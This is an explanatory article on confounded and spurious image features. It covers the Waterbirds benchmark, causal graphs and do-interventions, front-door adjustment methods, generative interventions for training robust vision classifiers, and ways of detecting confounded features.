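# Choosing and generating interventions on confounded image features to train robust vision models

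## Why confounded features mislead an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "pneumonia". Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of labeled pictures, adjusting its internal weights step by step until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't identify which part of a picture makes the label correct. If most waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them, water helps predict the label, and the network will probably use it.

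A *core feature* is a property of the image that makes the label correct wherever the picture comes from, such as the shape of a bird. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere; the standard example is water behind a bird. Spurious features mislead a classifier when pictures come from a new *environment* (many papers say "domain"), meaning the conditions under which a set of images was collected, such as the hospital, camera site or drawing style. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it later has to label is a *distribution shift*. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe a medical case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the X-rays of particular hospitals, which identify the hospital but carry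 no information about the lungs.

One remedy is to change the spurious features in training images, keep the object and its label the same, and train on the altered images. Researchers increasingly make these changes with generative models, which learn from existing images to produce new ones.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study reliance on backgrounds. They used images from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which provides a species name and a pixel-level outline for every bird. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) "waterbirds", and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of location photographs. The scenes showed either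 water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests).

The makers fixed the pairing themselves. In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and did the opposite with landbirds. That gives four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, with the sizes that *ExMap* (2024) lists:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
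| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). The validation and test sets split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images to measure accuracy on them.

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training set as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer f(x) for a picture x gets further from the label y:

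$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that every image counts equally in the average training loss, so large groups dominate it and a model can do badly on small groups without raising it much. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images. For the same reason, average accuracy can hide failures on small groups, and most work on the problem also reports *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst.

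Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. Its average test accuracy, weighted by the group proportions of the training set, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 91.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% for ERM on the same benchmark.

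Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including all the exceptions, which it seems to have memorised. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising hard, ERM's worst-group accuracy dropped to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same pattern across several datasets, with high overall accuracy but consistently poor accuracy on minority groups, often despite a perfect training score on those groups. A good training score on the exceptions is therefore no evidence that a model has stopped using the background.

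Is it really the background, though, and not just that some birds are hard? Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by making several versions of the training set. Where background and label agreed half the time, so that the background carried no information, ERM reached 91.9% on its worst group. At 95% agreement it reached 73.8%, and at 100%, with no exceptions to learn from, 38.4%. They then showed the same networks birds on a plain grey background, and all of them scored about 94% on the worst group. So the networks had learned what the birds look like, and on ordinary pictures the background simply outweighed it. (These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, which may have helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar results on other datasets without that head start.)

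The dataset also has flaws. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) noticed that some background scenes already contained birds and that some landbirds were labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names. After they removed the double-bird images and corrected the labels, ERM scored 80.8% on its worst group. They compared this with the published 60% and did not rerun ERM on the uncorrected images. The two later ERM results at 95% agreement are in the low seventies, so the errors probably explain less than the full twenty-point difference. After the cleaning, worst-group accuracy was still below the 94.0% average.

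### Confounders, backdoor paths and do(·)

In Waterbirds, bird and background are correlated because the dataset's makers paired them by a rule. In ordinary photographs, such a correlation tends to come from a common cause. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) gives the country where a picture was taken as an example. A photographer in Switzerland is more likely to find a cow on a green pasture than a camel or a desert. The country affects both the animal and the landscape, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. Such a common cause is called a *confounder*. A *confounded feature* is a spurious feature whose correlation with the label comes from a confounder.

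Three nodes are enough to draw it:

background (Z) ← place (C) → label (Y)

An arrow means "is a cause of". No arrow runs from the background (Z) to the label (Y), but the background still helps predict the label because one can infer the place from the background and then the label from the place. A path that starts against the direction of an arrow, as this one does at Z, is called a *backdoor path*. It makes Z and Y correlated even though Z has no effect on Y.

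The notation *do(·)* stands for an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how this differs from observation with an espresso machine. The reading on the built-in gauge is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero does not change the pressure.

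The same goes for backgrounds. To observe Z = water is to pick out the pictures that happen to show water, and those mostly come from places with waterbirds. To do(Z = water) is to put water into a picture regardless of where it came from. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from C to Z. The backdoor path disappears with it, and the background no longer has anything to say about the label:

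$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\,P(c \mid z) \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(y \mid do(z)) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\,P(c) = P(y)$$

Intervening on the background only replaces P(c | z) with P(c), because a background set by hand gives no information about the place. Other graphs are possible. In Waterbirds, an arrow runs directly from label to background because the dataset's makers chose each background according to the bird, but intervening on the background removes that arrow too.

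### The same thing with numbers

Suppose a photographer takes 1,000 pictures of birds on a coast and 1,000 in a forest. Every coast picture has water in the background and every forest picture has trees. On the coast 95% of the birds are waterbirds; in the forest 95% are landbirds. These invented counts follow:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 950 | 50 |
| Landbird | 50 | 950 |

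The rule "water means waterbird" is right on 1,900 of 2,000 pictures, or 95%. Suppose the bird's shape, which a branch or an odd pose sometimes obscures, gives the correct answer 90% of the time in every group. If empirical risk minimization (ERM) were limited to one of these two rules, it would result in the background rule, which has the lower average error.

Even when the classifier can use both clues, its best policy on average is to side with the background whenever the background and the shape disagree. The odds that the background indicates the right answer are 19 to 1, and for the shape they are 9 to 1. If a bird shaped like a landbird appears against water, the odds are therefore 19 to 9 for "waterbird", a probability of about 68%. Siding with the background gives 95% accuracy overall but gets all 100 exceptions wrong, so worst-group accuracy is zero.

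If the next batch of pictures instead shows mostly landbirds on beaches and ducks in the woods, the 950s and 50s in the table swap places. The background rule is then right on only 100 of 2,000 pictures (5%), while the shape rule is still right on 90%.

Finally, suppose someone repaints the background of every original picture according to a coin flip, without touching the bird. Each cell of the table now holds about 500 pictures, and the background rule is right half the time. In the notation above, P(waterbird | water) was 0.95, while P(waterbird | do(water)) is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. In the repainted pictures, the odds from the background are 1 to 1 and the bird's shape is the only clue left, so ERM learns to use the shape with no change to the training method.

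However, the model that uses only shape scores 90% on new pictures from the original coast and forest, where the background rule would have scored 95%. Randomising a feature stops the model from relying on a clue that works as long as nothing changes, so whether it is worthwhile depends on where future pictures will come from.

### Why more pictures of the same kind do not help

Collecting more data from the same places does not solve the problem. Ten times as many photographs from the same coast and forest would put 9,500 in each large cell and 500 in each small one. The background rule would still be right 95% of the time and the shape rule 90%, so ERM would still prefer the background. The larger sample would only make the 95% estimate more precise. Kaddour and colleagues explain the general point using *identifiability*. A causal quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the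 observed distribution. If it is not identifiable, it stays out of reach "regardless of how much data we have". Pictures and labels alone cannot distinguish a world where the background partly determines which label is correct from one where both merely depend on an unrecorded place, since the two worlds can produce the same table.

Collecting more pictures adds exceptions to the usual pairing of background and label, but slowly, because 95 of every 100 new pictures repeat that pairing. If background and label always agree in the source, there are no exceptions to collect. With enough exceptions, a network could in principle learn to rely on the bird's shape alone, provided that shape perfectly determines the label.

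Generating images has the same problem. If a generative model is trained on the 2,000 photographs and learns their distribution well, about 9,500 of every 10,000 waterbirds it generates will be on water. Drawing images from a generator without changing any chosen feature is called *observational sampling*, and it reproduces the correlations in the training data. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* against earlier work that enlarged training sets with plain samples. The background in those samples still depends on the confounder, so the spurious correlation remains.

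Experiments mostly support this, though generators don't reproduce their training data exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and compared how often each attribute appeared in the training images and in the generated ones. The frequency shifted by 0.71 percentage points on average for clear-cut attributes and by at least 3.25 for attributes that come in degrees. They link the larger shift to the classifier used to count the attributes. The study counted attributes one at a time, so it provides little direct evidence about pairs such as bird and background. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied pairs in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. They found that sampling settings can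 strengthen or weaken a correlation even when the trained model stays fixed, and they cite an earlier study in which a diffusion model trained on Waterbirds strengthened the link between bird and background. Plain sampling may therefore change the correlation in either direction, but nothing in it makes the background independent of the label.

Processing a dataset cannot add information about its source, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) applies this result to generators trained on the same dataset they are used to enlarge. The paper is about time series, but the argument also applies to images. Synthetic samples can reduce noise in an estimate while adding some bias, but they contain no information about the system that was not already in the real sample. A generator trained on a wider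 collection does add outside information, but it also brings in that collection's correlations.

A *generative intervention* instead uses the same kind of model to change a chosen feature of an image independently of the label, for instance by giving waterbirds and landbirds the same mixture of backgrounds. The inequality still applies, and the new information comes from a person, who knows that a duck in a forest is still a duck and so decides that the background may vary. If that judgement is wrong, the generator will not correct it. Taken literally, an intervention has to happen in the world; Ilse and colleagues remark that one would have to physically move a cow to a desert. An edited picture only simulates this, and does so well to the extent that the edit changes the landscape without changing the cow.

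Anyone repairing a classifier by intervening on confounded features has several decisions to make. They have to draw a graph of what they believe causes what, which justifies changing some features and keeping others. They have to find out which features correlate with the label in their data, then choose which of those to randomise, bearing in mind that some may be part of what makes the label correct. They also have to choose a generator and decide how far to push each change, since too small an edit leaves the correlation in place and too large an edit may destroy the object being classified. They need to check that the edits changed only what they were supposed to. Then they must decide whether to train on the results as extra labelled images or as pairs that the network should treat alike, and which shifted data and rival methods would make a fair test.

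## Drawing the causal graph and stating its assumptions

A causal graph for image classification has to put the label either before the picture or after it. When a photographer sets out to photograph a cow, the label comes first and determines the shape in the picture. The label comes last when an annotator looks at a finished picture and types "cow". Researchers have drawn both versions, and the reason it is safe to change the background differs between them.

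### A label that causes the image

Ilse and colleagues use six variables. The hidden common cause c (the country, in their example) affects both the environment d and the label y. The environment causes some features of the picture, h_d, such as the colours of the landscape. The label causes others, h_y, such as the shape of the animal. Together they make up the image x:

c → d → h_d → x

c → y → h_y → x

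Predicting y from x here means inferring a cause from its effect, known as *anticausal* prediction. The landscape predicts the animal only through d and c. No arrow leads from h_d to y, so replacing h_d with random values does not change the label.

Doing this on a finished picture requires one more condition, which Ilse and colleagues call *intervention-augmentation equivariance*. If f is the process that turns features into an image, and aug is the edit, then

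$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d, h_y)\big) = f\big(do(h_d),\, h_y\big)$$

Editing the image must give the same result as changing the feature before the photo was taken. A random hue shift meets this condition if colour belongs entirely to h_d.

The graph does not have to be exactly right for the intervention to work. In one test on coloured handwritten digits, the experimenters chose each digit's colour partly from its label, which adds an arrow from y to h_d that the graph lacks. Randomly changing hue and position still raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%. A quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so a model that goes by shape can reach only about 75%. The intervention also removes the extra arrow, as it does in Waterbirds.

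### An image that causes the label

Mao, Cha and colleagues put the annotator last. A hidden confounder C drives both the nuisance factors Z, such as background and viewpoint, and the label Y. A separate variable F generates the object. Z and F produce the nuisance features X_Z and the core features X_F, which combine into the picture X:

C → Z → X_Z → X

F → X_F → X

X → Y ← C

The graph has no direct arrow from F to Y because the picture already contains everything about the object that the annotator uses. However, a directed path now runs from the background to the label through the picture. Mao, Cha and colleagues reply that a directed path is necessary for a causal effect but not sufficient. An annotator who ignores the hand holding a ladle will write "ladle" whether or not the hand is in the picture. This claim about annotators does not follow from the graph alone.

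The goal is to estimate P(Y | do(X)), the distribution of labels if someone set the pixels from outside. Pictures and labels alone do not determine it because the confounder C is hidden. But if someone sets the confounded features Z independently of C and leaves F alone, the backdoor path closes and P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)). Ordinary training on the altered pictures then estimates P(Y | do(X)). The altered pictures are made by steering an image generator.

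Read literally, this graph implies that object shape and background are uncorrelated in the training data, because F has no connection to C. In Waterbirds they are strongly correlated, since 95% of the waterbird shapes are on water. Adding an arrow from C to F would fix the mismatch, but it would also open a backdoor path through the core features that remains after the intervention on Z, so the equality would hold only approximately.

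### A node for what changes between environments

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, keep the annotator last and add a node S, which works like a switch: 0 in the training environment and 1 in the new one. Two hidden variables feed the picture. U_X holds nuisance factors such as the background, and the "concept vector" U_XY holds whatever produces both the core features of the object and its label:

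S → X ← U_X

U_XY → X → Y

U_XY → Y

S points only at the picture, so the concepts and the labelling process are assumed to stay the same everywhere, while the way pictures combine objects with surroundings may change. The hidden common cause here is the idea of the bird itself, whereas in the 2020 graph it brought in the unwanted background.

A quantity is *transportable* if its value in one environment also holds in another. The paper has three propositions about this.

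An ordinary classifier learns P(Y | X), which is not transportable. S and U_XY both cause X, and knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. For example, if the lawn is wet and it did not rain, a sprinkler probably ran. The same picture can therefore imply a different concept, and so a different label, in a different environment.

P(Y | do(X)) is transportable because setting the pixels from outside deletes all arrows into X, including the one from S. It equals the sum over u of P(y | x, u) P(u), and neither factor depends on S.

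Images and labels alone do not identify P(Y | do(X)). Suppose an image X and its label Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and always agree. The same data would result whether the annotator copied the label from the image or a hidden coin flip determined both. Forcing X to 1 makes Y certain to be 1 in the first case, but leaves the probability at 50% in the second.

### Three more assumptions and an estimator

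To get past the third proposition, Mao, Xia and colleagues assume more:

- *Decomposition.* Each picture splits into core factors k and spurious factors w. The spurious factors are low-level material such as patches of blue or feather texture. The core factors refine this material into something like "waterbird shape", which is what the annotator goes by.
- *Sufficient representation.* A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers r that loses nothing about k.
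- *Selective prediction.* A second network receives r from one picture and a second picture x′. It predicts the label that the true labelling process would give to the core factors of the first picture combined with the spurious factors of the second.

The derivation is short. Setting x means setting k and w, and w has no effect of its own on the label, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(k)). Conditioning on w blocks the backdoor paths from k to y, which gives the sum over w′ of P(y | k, w′) P(w′). The other two assumptions then replace k and w′, which nobody observes, with r and x′:

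$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{x',\,r} P(x')\;\hat P(y \mid r, x')\;\hat P(r \mid x)$$

The first phase of training produces the representation r, using either a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images so that it can rebuild them) or a pretrained network. In the second phase, the algorithm draws a training picture with its r and label, draws another picture x′ at random from the same category, and trains a second network to predict the label from r and x′. This network receives x′ as a bag of small patches, which destroys the overall shape but keeps colour, texture and background. The hope is that it will take the spurious information from the patches and only the shape from r. To classify a new picture, the algorithm pairs its r with 256 training pictures from all categories and averages the predictions, so that the result doesn't depend on any particular background. It repeats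 this for ten draws of r.

The paper also reports a version with the same trained network but a single forward pass instead of the averaging. This makes it possible to see how much the causal formula adds at test time. The figures are accuracy in percent on shifted data:

| Test | ERM | Single pass | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 8.3 | 38.8 | 51.4 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
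| ImageNet-Rendition, ResNet-50 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet-Rendition, SimCLR | 37.8 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, SimCLR | 27.4 | 24.9 | 29.5 |

ImageNet-Rendition contains art and cartoons of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000. On Waterbirds, about 20 of the 26 points gained come from the two-branch network and six from the averaging. With SimCLR, a representation learned without labels, the single pass is worse than ERM, and the whole gain comes from the averaging.

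Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look. The ERM baseline on Waterbirds is 52.0%, well below the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues and the 73.8% reported by Kirichenko and colleagues. Measured against the 73.8% baseline, the improvement would be about four points. For the two ImageNet sets, Mao, Xia and colleagues report the best validation accuracy because there is no separate test split. RSC, a rival method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, beat their method on ImageNet-Rendition with two of the three supervised networks (33.3% against 32.2% with ResNet-50). Mao, Xia and colleagues suggest that supervised training may have discarded some core information, which would break the second assumption. Accuracy on familiar data also fell, from 99.5% to 82.9% on the coloured digits but only from 97.3% to 96.8% on Waterbirds.

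The third assumption seems the most fragile. The second network is trained only on pairs from the same category, but at test time it has to make a prediction from a waterbird's r and patches from a landbird picture. Nothing in the training data shows the right output for such a pair.

### The front-door approach

*Backdoor adjustment* averages over the confounder, as in the formula for do(z) in the coast-and-forest example, and so requires someone to name and measure it. *Front-door adjustment* uses a mediator M instead, a variable through which the whole effect of X on Y passes (X → M → Y), while a hidden C affects X and Y but not M directly. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, derive it by applying the do-operator twice. Nothing confounds X and M, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). The only backdoor path from M to Y runs through X, so averaging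 over X blocks it. Together these give

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x')$$

Mao, Xia and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the 2022 estimator. However, their r stands in for the image and its core factors and is not strictly a mediator.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (CICF), cut a network in two and take the output of the early layers, h(x), as the mediator. Since h is a fixed function, each picture has only one possible value of m, and the outer sum disappears. P(y | h(x), x′), the influence of another picture x′ on the prediction for x, is harder to model because later layers given both inputs could ignore x′. CICF therefore defines this influence as the prediction for x after the later layers are updated with one gradient step on x′.

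Averaging over every x′ would be too slow, so CICF uses a first-order approximation that reduces the average to a single step along the average gradient of the training set. It estimates this gradient by sorting each class into three clusters and sampling from all of them. The algorithm takes this trial step, measures the loss on another batch with the new weights, and updates the original weights to reduce that loss.

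Li and colleagues tested CICF on four collections that each contain several environments, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. PACS, for instance, has photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. AutoAugment is a standard package of automatic image alterations. The figures are average accuracy in percent:

| | ERM | ERM + CICF | AutoAugment | AutoAugment + CICF |
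|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.5 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| Digits-DG | 73.7 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home | 64.2 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| VLCS | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 74.7 |

The gains are consistent, and the clustering adds only 4.8% to the training time on PACS. However, the gains may not come from front-door adjustment. MAML, an older method that also takes a trial gradient step before measuring the loss, matched CICF on Digits-DG without AutoAugment (76.5%), though it barely helped on PACS (79.6%). Li and colleagues interpret the similarity between the methods as a causal explanation of why MAML works, but one could equally interpret CICF as MAML with better sampling.

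The proof that h(x) is a valid mediator also has gaps. It traces the path from picture to label through the network, but the network only produces predictions, and the labels came from people who never saw h(x). A second problem is positivity. For a two-valued mediator, *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) requires each value to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of X. Li and colleagues argue that CICF is safe because h(x) always occurs together with x. But the formula also pairs h(x) with every other picture, and a fixed network will hardly ever produce the same h(x) from a different picture. The data contain no such cases, so the gradient step fills them in by definition.

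Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2022) fill them in more visibly in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*. Their mediator is the content of a picture, and they combine it with x′ by repainting x in the style of x′. The classifier then averages its predictions over three repainted versions, both in training and at test time. On PACS, ERM reached 79.5% and ERM with CICF reached 81.9%. Using the repainted pictures as ordinary extra training data gave 84.8%, and adding the causal training loss raised this to 84.9%. The full method, which also averages at test time, reached 86.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the style of the pictures, which is an intervention on an explicitly named feature.

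Recent papers still use front-door adjustment. *CausalFSFG* (2025) uses it to distinguish similar categories from a few examples, and *Bridge* (2026) uses it to generalise across environments. The method is appealing because it doesn't require a list of confounders, but it still needs a mediator that captures the object and leaves out the background. CICF worked best with the shallowest layers, which probably still contain most of the background.

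### Does the direction of the arrow matter?

The strongest objection to the graphs in which annotation comes last is in an imagined dialogue between two students at the end of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). If people label pictures by looking at them, in nearly the same way everywhere, then P(Y | X) is stable across environments and ERM should do well. This objection applies to the first proposition of the 2022 paper, whose graph allows P(Y | X) to change but does not require it to. If the pixels determine the label, U_XY gives no further information about the label once the picture is known, and P(Y | X) stays the same.

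Yet ERM fails on Waterbirds, where the bird's shape nearly always determines the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) offers an explanation that does not depend on the graph. It proves, for a linear model, that standard training can rely more on a shortcut than on a stable feature even when the stable feature fully determines the label. This happens because gradient descent favours the solution with the widest margin between the classes, and using the shortcut widens the margin. Interventions may therefore still be needed when P(Y | X) is stable, because a network trained on limited data may not learn that distribution.

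The causal direction between label and input matters a lot for methods that add a penalty to the training loss. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing Z, and whatever in the input depends on it, never changes the prediction. They show that such a predictor f satisfies a different independence condition under each graph. If the label causes the input, f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z, f(X) is independent of Z overall. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly concludes that the right constraint depends on whether the label causes the attribute or only shares a confounder with it.

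In the invented coast and forest example, the wrong choice would greatly reduce accuracy. A perfect bird classifier answers "waterbird" on 950 of the 1,000 water pictures and 50 of the 1,000 land pictures. It passes the first test because its answers do not depend on the background among waterbirds or among landbirds. It fails the second, which requires it to answer "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. Any classifier that meets that requirement is right at most 55% of the time.

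Veitch and colleagues saw the same kind of damage in experiments on text. In product reviews where the label causes the wording, they planted a spurious signal in the words "the" and "a" and then reversed it. The matching penalty reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty got it no lower than 2.8%, and hurt accuracy when strong. On real reviews, the mismatched penalty made a model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did.

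Randomising the feature avoids most of this. If a coin flip decides the background, the background is independent of the bird and the label, so a perfect bird classifier passes both tests. The causal direction still affects the reason for keeping the old label. If the label comes before the image, repainting the background cannot affect it. If an annotator assigns the label after seeing the image, the old label is right only if the annotator would also give it to the edited image, which researchers can check by asking annotators.

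### What the data can check

If the background has been measured, one can test whether it correlates with the label and with the object's shape. The 2020 graph as drawn rules out a correlation with shape. One can also test a trained model for the traces of invariance that Veitch and colleagues derived. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because the traces concern averages over many examples, while invariance must hold for each one.

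Many of the other assumptions cannot be tested. The coin-flip example shows that data cannot always distinguish an effect from a hidden common cause. Ilse and colleagues admit that in real applications one usually cannot confirm that an alteration changed all of h_d and none of h_y. For the 2022 estimator, one can get evidence about the second assumption by checking how well r predicts the label on shifted data. One can test the third by building images with known objects and backgrounds, but the decomposition itself remains a judgement about how images arise.

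*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that people can rarely write down the data-generating process in detail, and even more rarely know how it will shift. It describes an alternative, which is to count a correlation as causal if it holds in both training and test conditions. This approach needs data from several environments, and it will wrongly treat a background as causal if the background happens to correlate with the label in all of them.

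### When a "spurious" feature helps to define the class

If the graph is wrong about a feature, randomising that feature can remove information the classifier needs. Ilse and colleagues simulated this with ten numerical features, five caused by the environment and five by the label, varying how many of each received heavy noise. Adding noise to only the five environment features worked as well as removing them. Each label feature that received noise raised the error. Even so, the model beat ERM without noise as long as at least three environment features received noise. An imperfect intervention can therefore still help, at least in a linear simulation.

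On PACS the damage was greater. Random rotations alone caused a drastic drop in accuracy, probably because animals and people are usually upright and the model had been using that. A rotated horse is still a horse, so a feature can be unsafe to randomise even if changing it leaves the label the same. Applying all ten candidate alterations at once gave 58.8% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for plain ERM and 74.9% for colour changes alone, which a selection procedure had picked.

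Their rotated digits are a milder case. They treat orientation as purely environmental and rotate training digits by any angle, although an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9. Average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 95.9%, so confusion between the two digits must have done little harm compared with the gain.

Perfect invariance can discard useful information even when the graph is right. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor leaves out any part of the input that Z influences and that also influences the label, "even when this information is useful in every domain". In their example, enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, and readers find longer reviews more helpful, so a model that must ignore enthusiasm can't use length either. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) mentions work that keeps some non-causal features because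 they give useful context. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) tries to use features whose link to the label varies between environments instead of discarding them.

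## Finding the features that are confounded with the label

The background of every Waterbirds image is known, but ordinary photographs usually come with only a label, so someone has to suspect a feature and then test whether it is confounded with that label.

There are two things to test about a candidate feature Z. It may be correlated with the label in the data, and a trained model f may use it:

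$$P(y \mid z) \neq P(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) \neq f(x') \ \text{ for pictures } x, x' \text{ that differ only in } z$$

Networks trained on data with the same correlation between Z and the label can rely on Z to different degrees. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) tested networks that divide an image into patches, removing one patch at a time to measure how much the output depended on patches outside the object. On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture relied on these patches to very different degrees, depending on the training method. A correlated feature that a network doesn't currently use is still worth listing, since the network may start using it once an intervention removes an easier one.

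### Measuring the correlation when nobody has recorded the feature

ImageNet has no labels for background or viewpoint. Mao, Cha and colleagues got around this by making pictures in which they knew these nuisance features and training a network to estimate them:

1. BigGAN, a generator that draws a picture of any requested ImageNet class, makes ten pictures per class. A setting that limits variety keeps them close to a standard view on a typical background.
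2. The experimenters shift each picture along 55 directions in the generator's internal space, which change things like viewpoint and background. They use five random step sizes per direction and record each one.
3. A ResNet-34 learns to estimate the shifts from the finished picture. Its average error on held-out generated pictures is 0.36, compared with about 5.6 for guessing.
4. The same network processes real ImageNet photographs and gives a list of estimated nuisance values for each.
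5. A small four-layer network tries to predict the class from that list alone.

If the nuisances were independent of the label, the last network could do no better than chance. On ImageNet its accuracy was up to eight times chance. This shows a clear correlation, but the network is still a poor classifier, since eight times chance would be 8% accuracy with 100 classes and 0.8% with 1,000. The correlation persisted in training data from four common augmentation methods, one of which added plain BigGAN samples, but disappeared in images whose nuisances the experimenters had randomised.

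Mao, Cha and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because BigGAN may have learned only some of the nuisances. The list omits any feature that BigGAN cannot vary. Adding more directions did produce stronger correlations.

The bound holds only if the estimated values describe nothing but nuisances. Suppose one direction stretches the picture. A network that has learned to detect stretching might give a high value to any long, thin object, such as a ladle, so the value would partly encode the object's shape. This would raise the estimated correlation, possibly above the true one.

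The experimenters checked whether the estimated nuisances contain object features by training a network to predict the class from them, and it did no better than chance. They presumably used generated pictures, since the main result was that the same procedure beat chance on real photographs. In the generated pictures the shifts are random for every class, so an accurate estimate contains no class information. Real photographs are less like the training pictures, so the estimates may pick up object features there. The chance-level result on randomised pictures has the same weakness, because BigGAN made those too. A better test would use photographs of objects on deliberately varied backgrounds and from varied angles. If the estimated nuisances still predicted the class there, they would be picking up object features.

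The measurement is good evidence that ImageNet has such correlations, but weaker evidence of their size. It also combines all the directions into one number, so it doesn't show which feature to randomise.

### Attention maps of misclassified images

A model's mistakes can point to the features it uses. SCGS, a method from Li, Nie and colleagues' *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024), starts from the training images that an ERM model misclassifies. It clusters these images within each class, in the hope that each cluster reflects a different spurious feature, and samples 20% of them. Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to make a heat map of the regions behind a prediction, then highlights what led to the wrong answer. If the model mistook a dog on a bed for a cat, the highlighted region is probably the bed. SCGS keeps that region and uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image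 model, to repaint the rest with the true label as the prompt. It then adds the resulting images of dogs on beds to the training set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs in which the type of animal correlates with the furniture, and the CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which few men in the dataset have. "No map" means Stable Diffusion reworked the whole misclassified image without a heat map.

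| | ERM | No map | SCGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.2 | 68.8 | 75.3 |
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 64.5 | 69.6 |

Without the heat map, the method still achieved about half of its gain on MetaShift and Waterbirds and nearly four fifths on CelebA. Much of the benefit therefore comes from generating extra versions of hard images, whether or not the method has located the spurious feature.

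SCGS needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it relies on the network's mistakes. It would have none to use if the network had memorised the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' seems to have done. Engineers would then have to stop training earlier or hold out some images to obtain mistakes. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) instead checks the training images on which the model is most confident, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features. People describe what should matter for each class, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compares these descriptions with the explanation maps.

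A more basic limitation of heat maps is that they show where a feature is but not what it is. A map that highlights a bird's wing looks the same whether the network uses the wing's shape, colour or size.

### Changing one feature at a time in a generator

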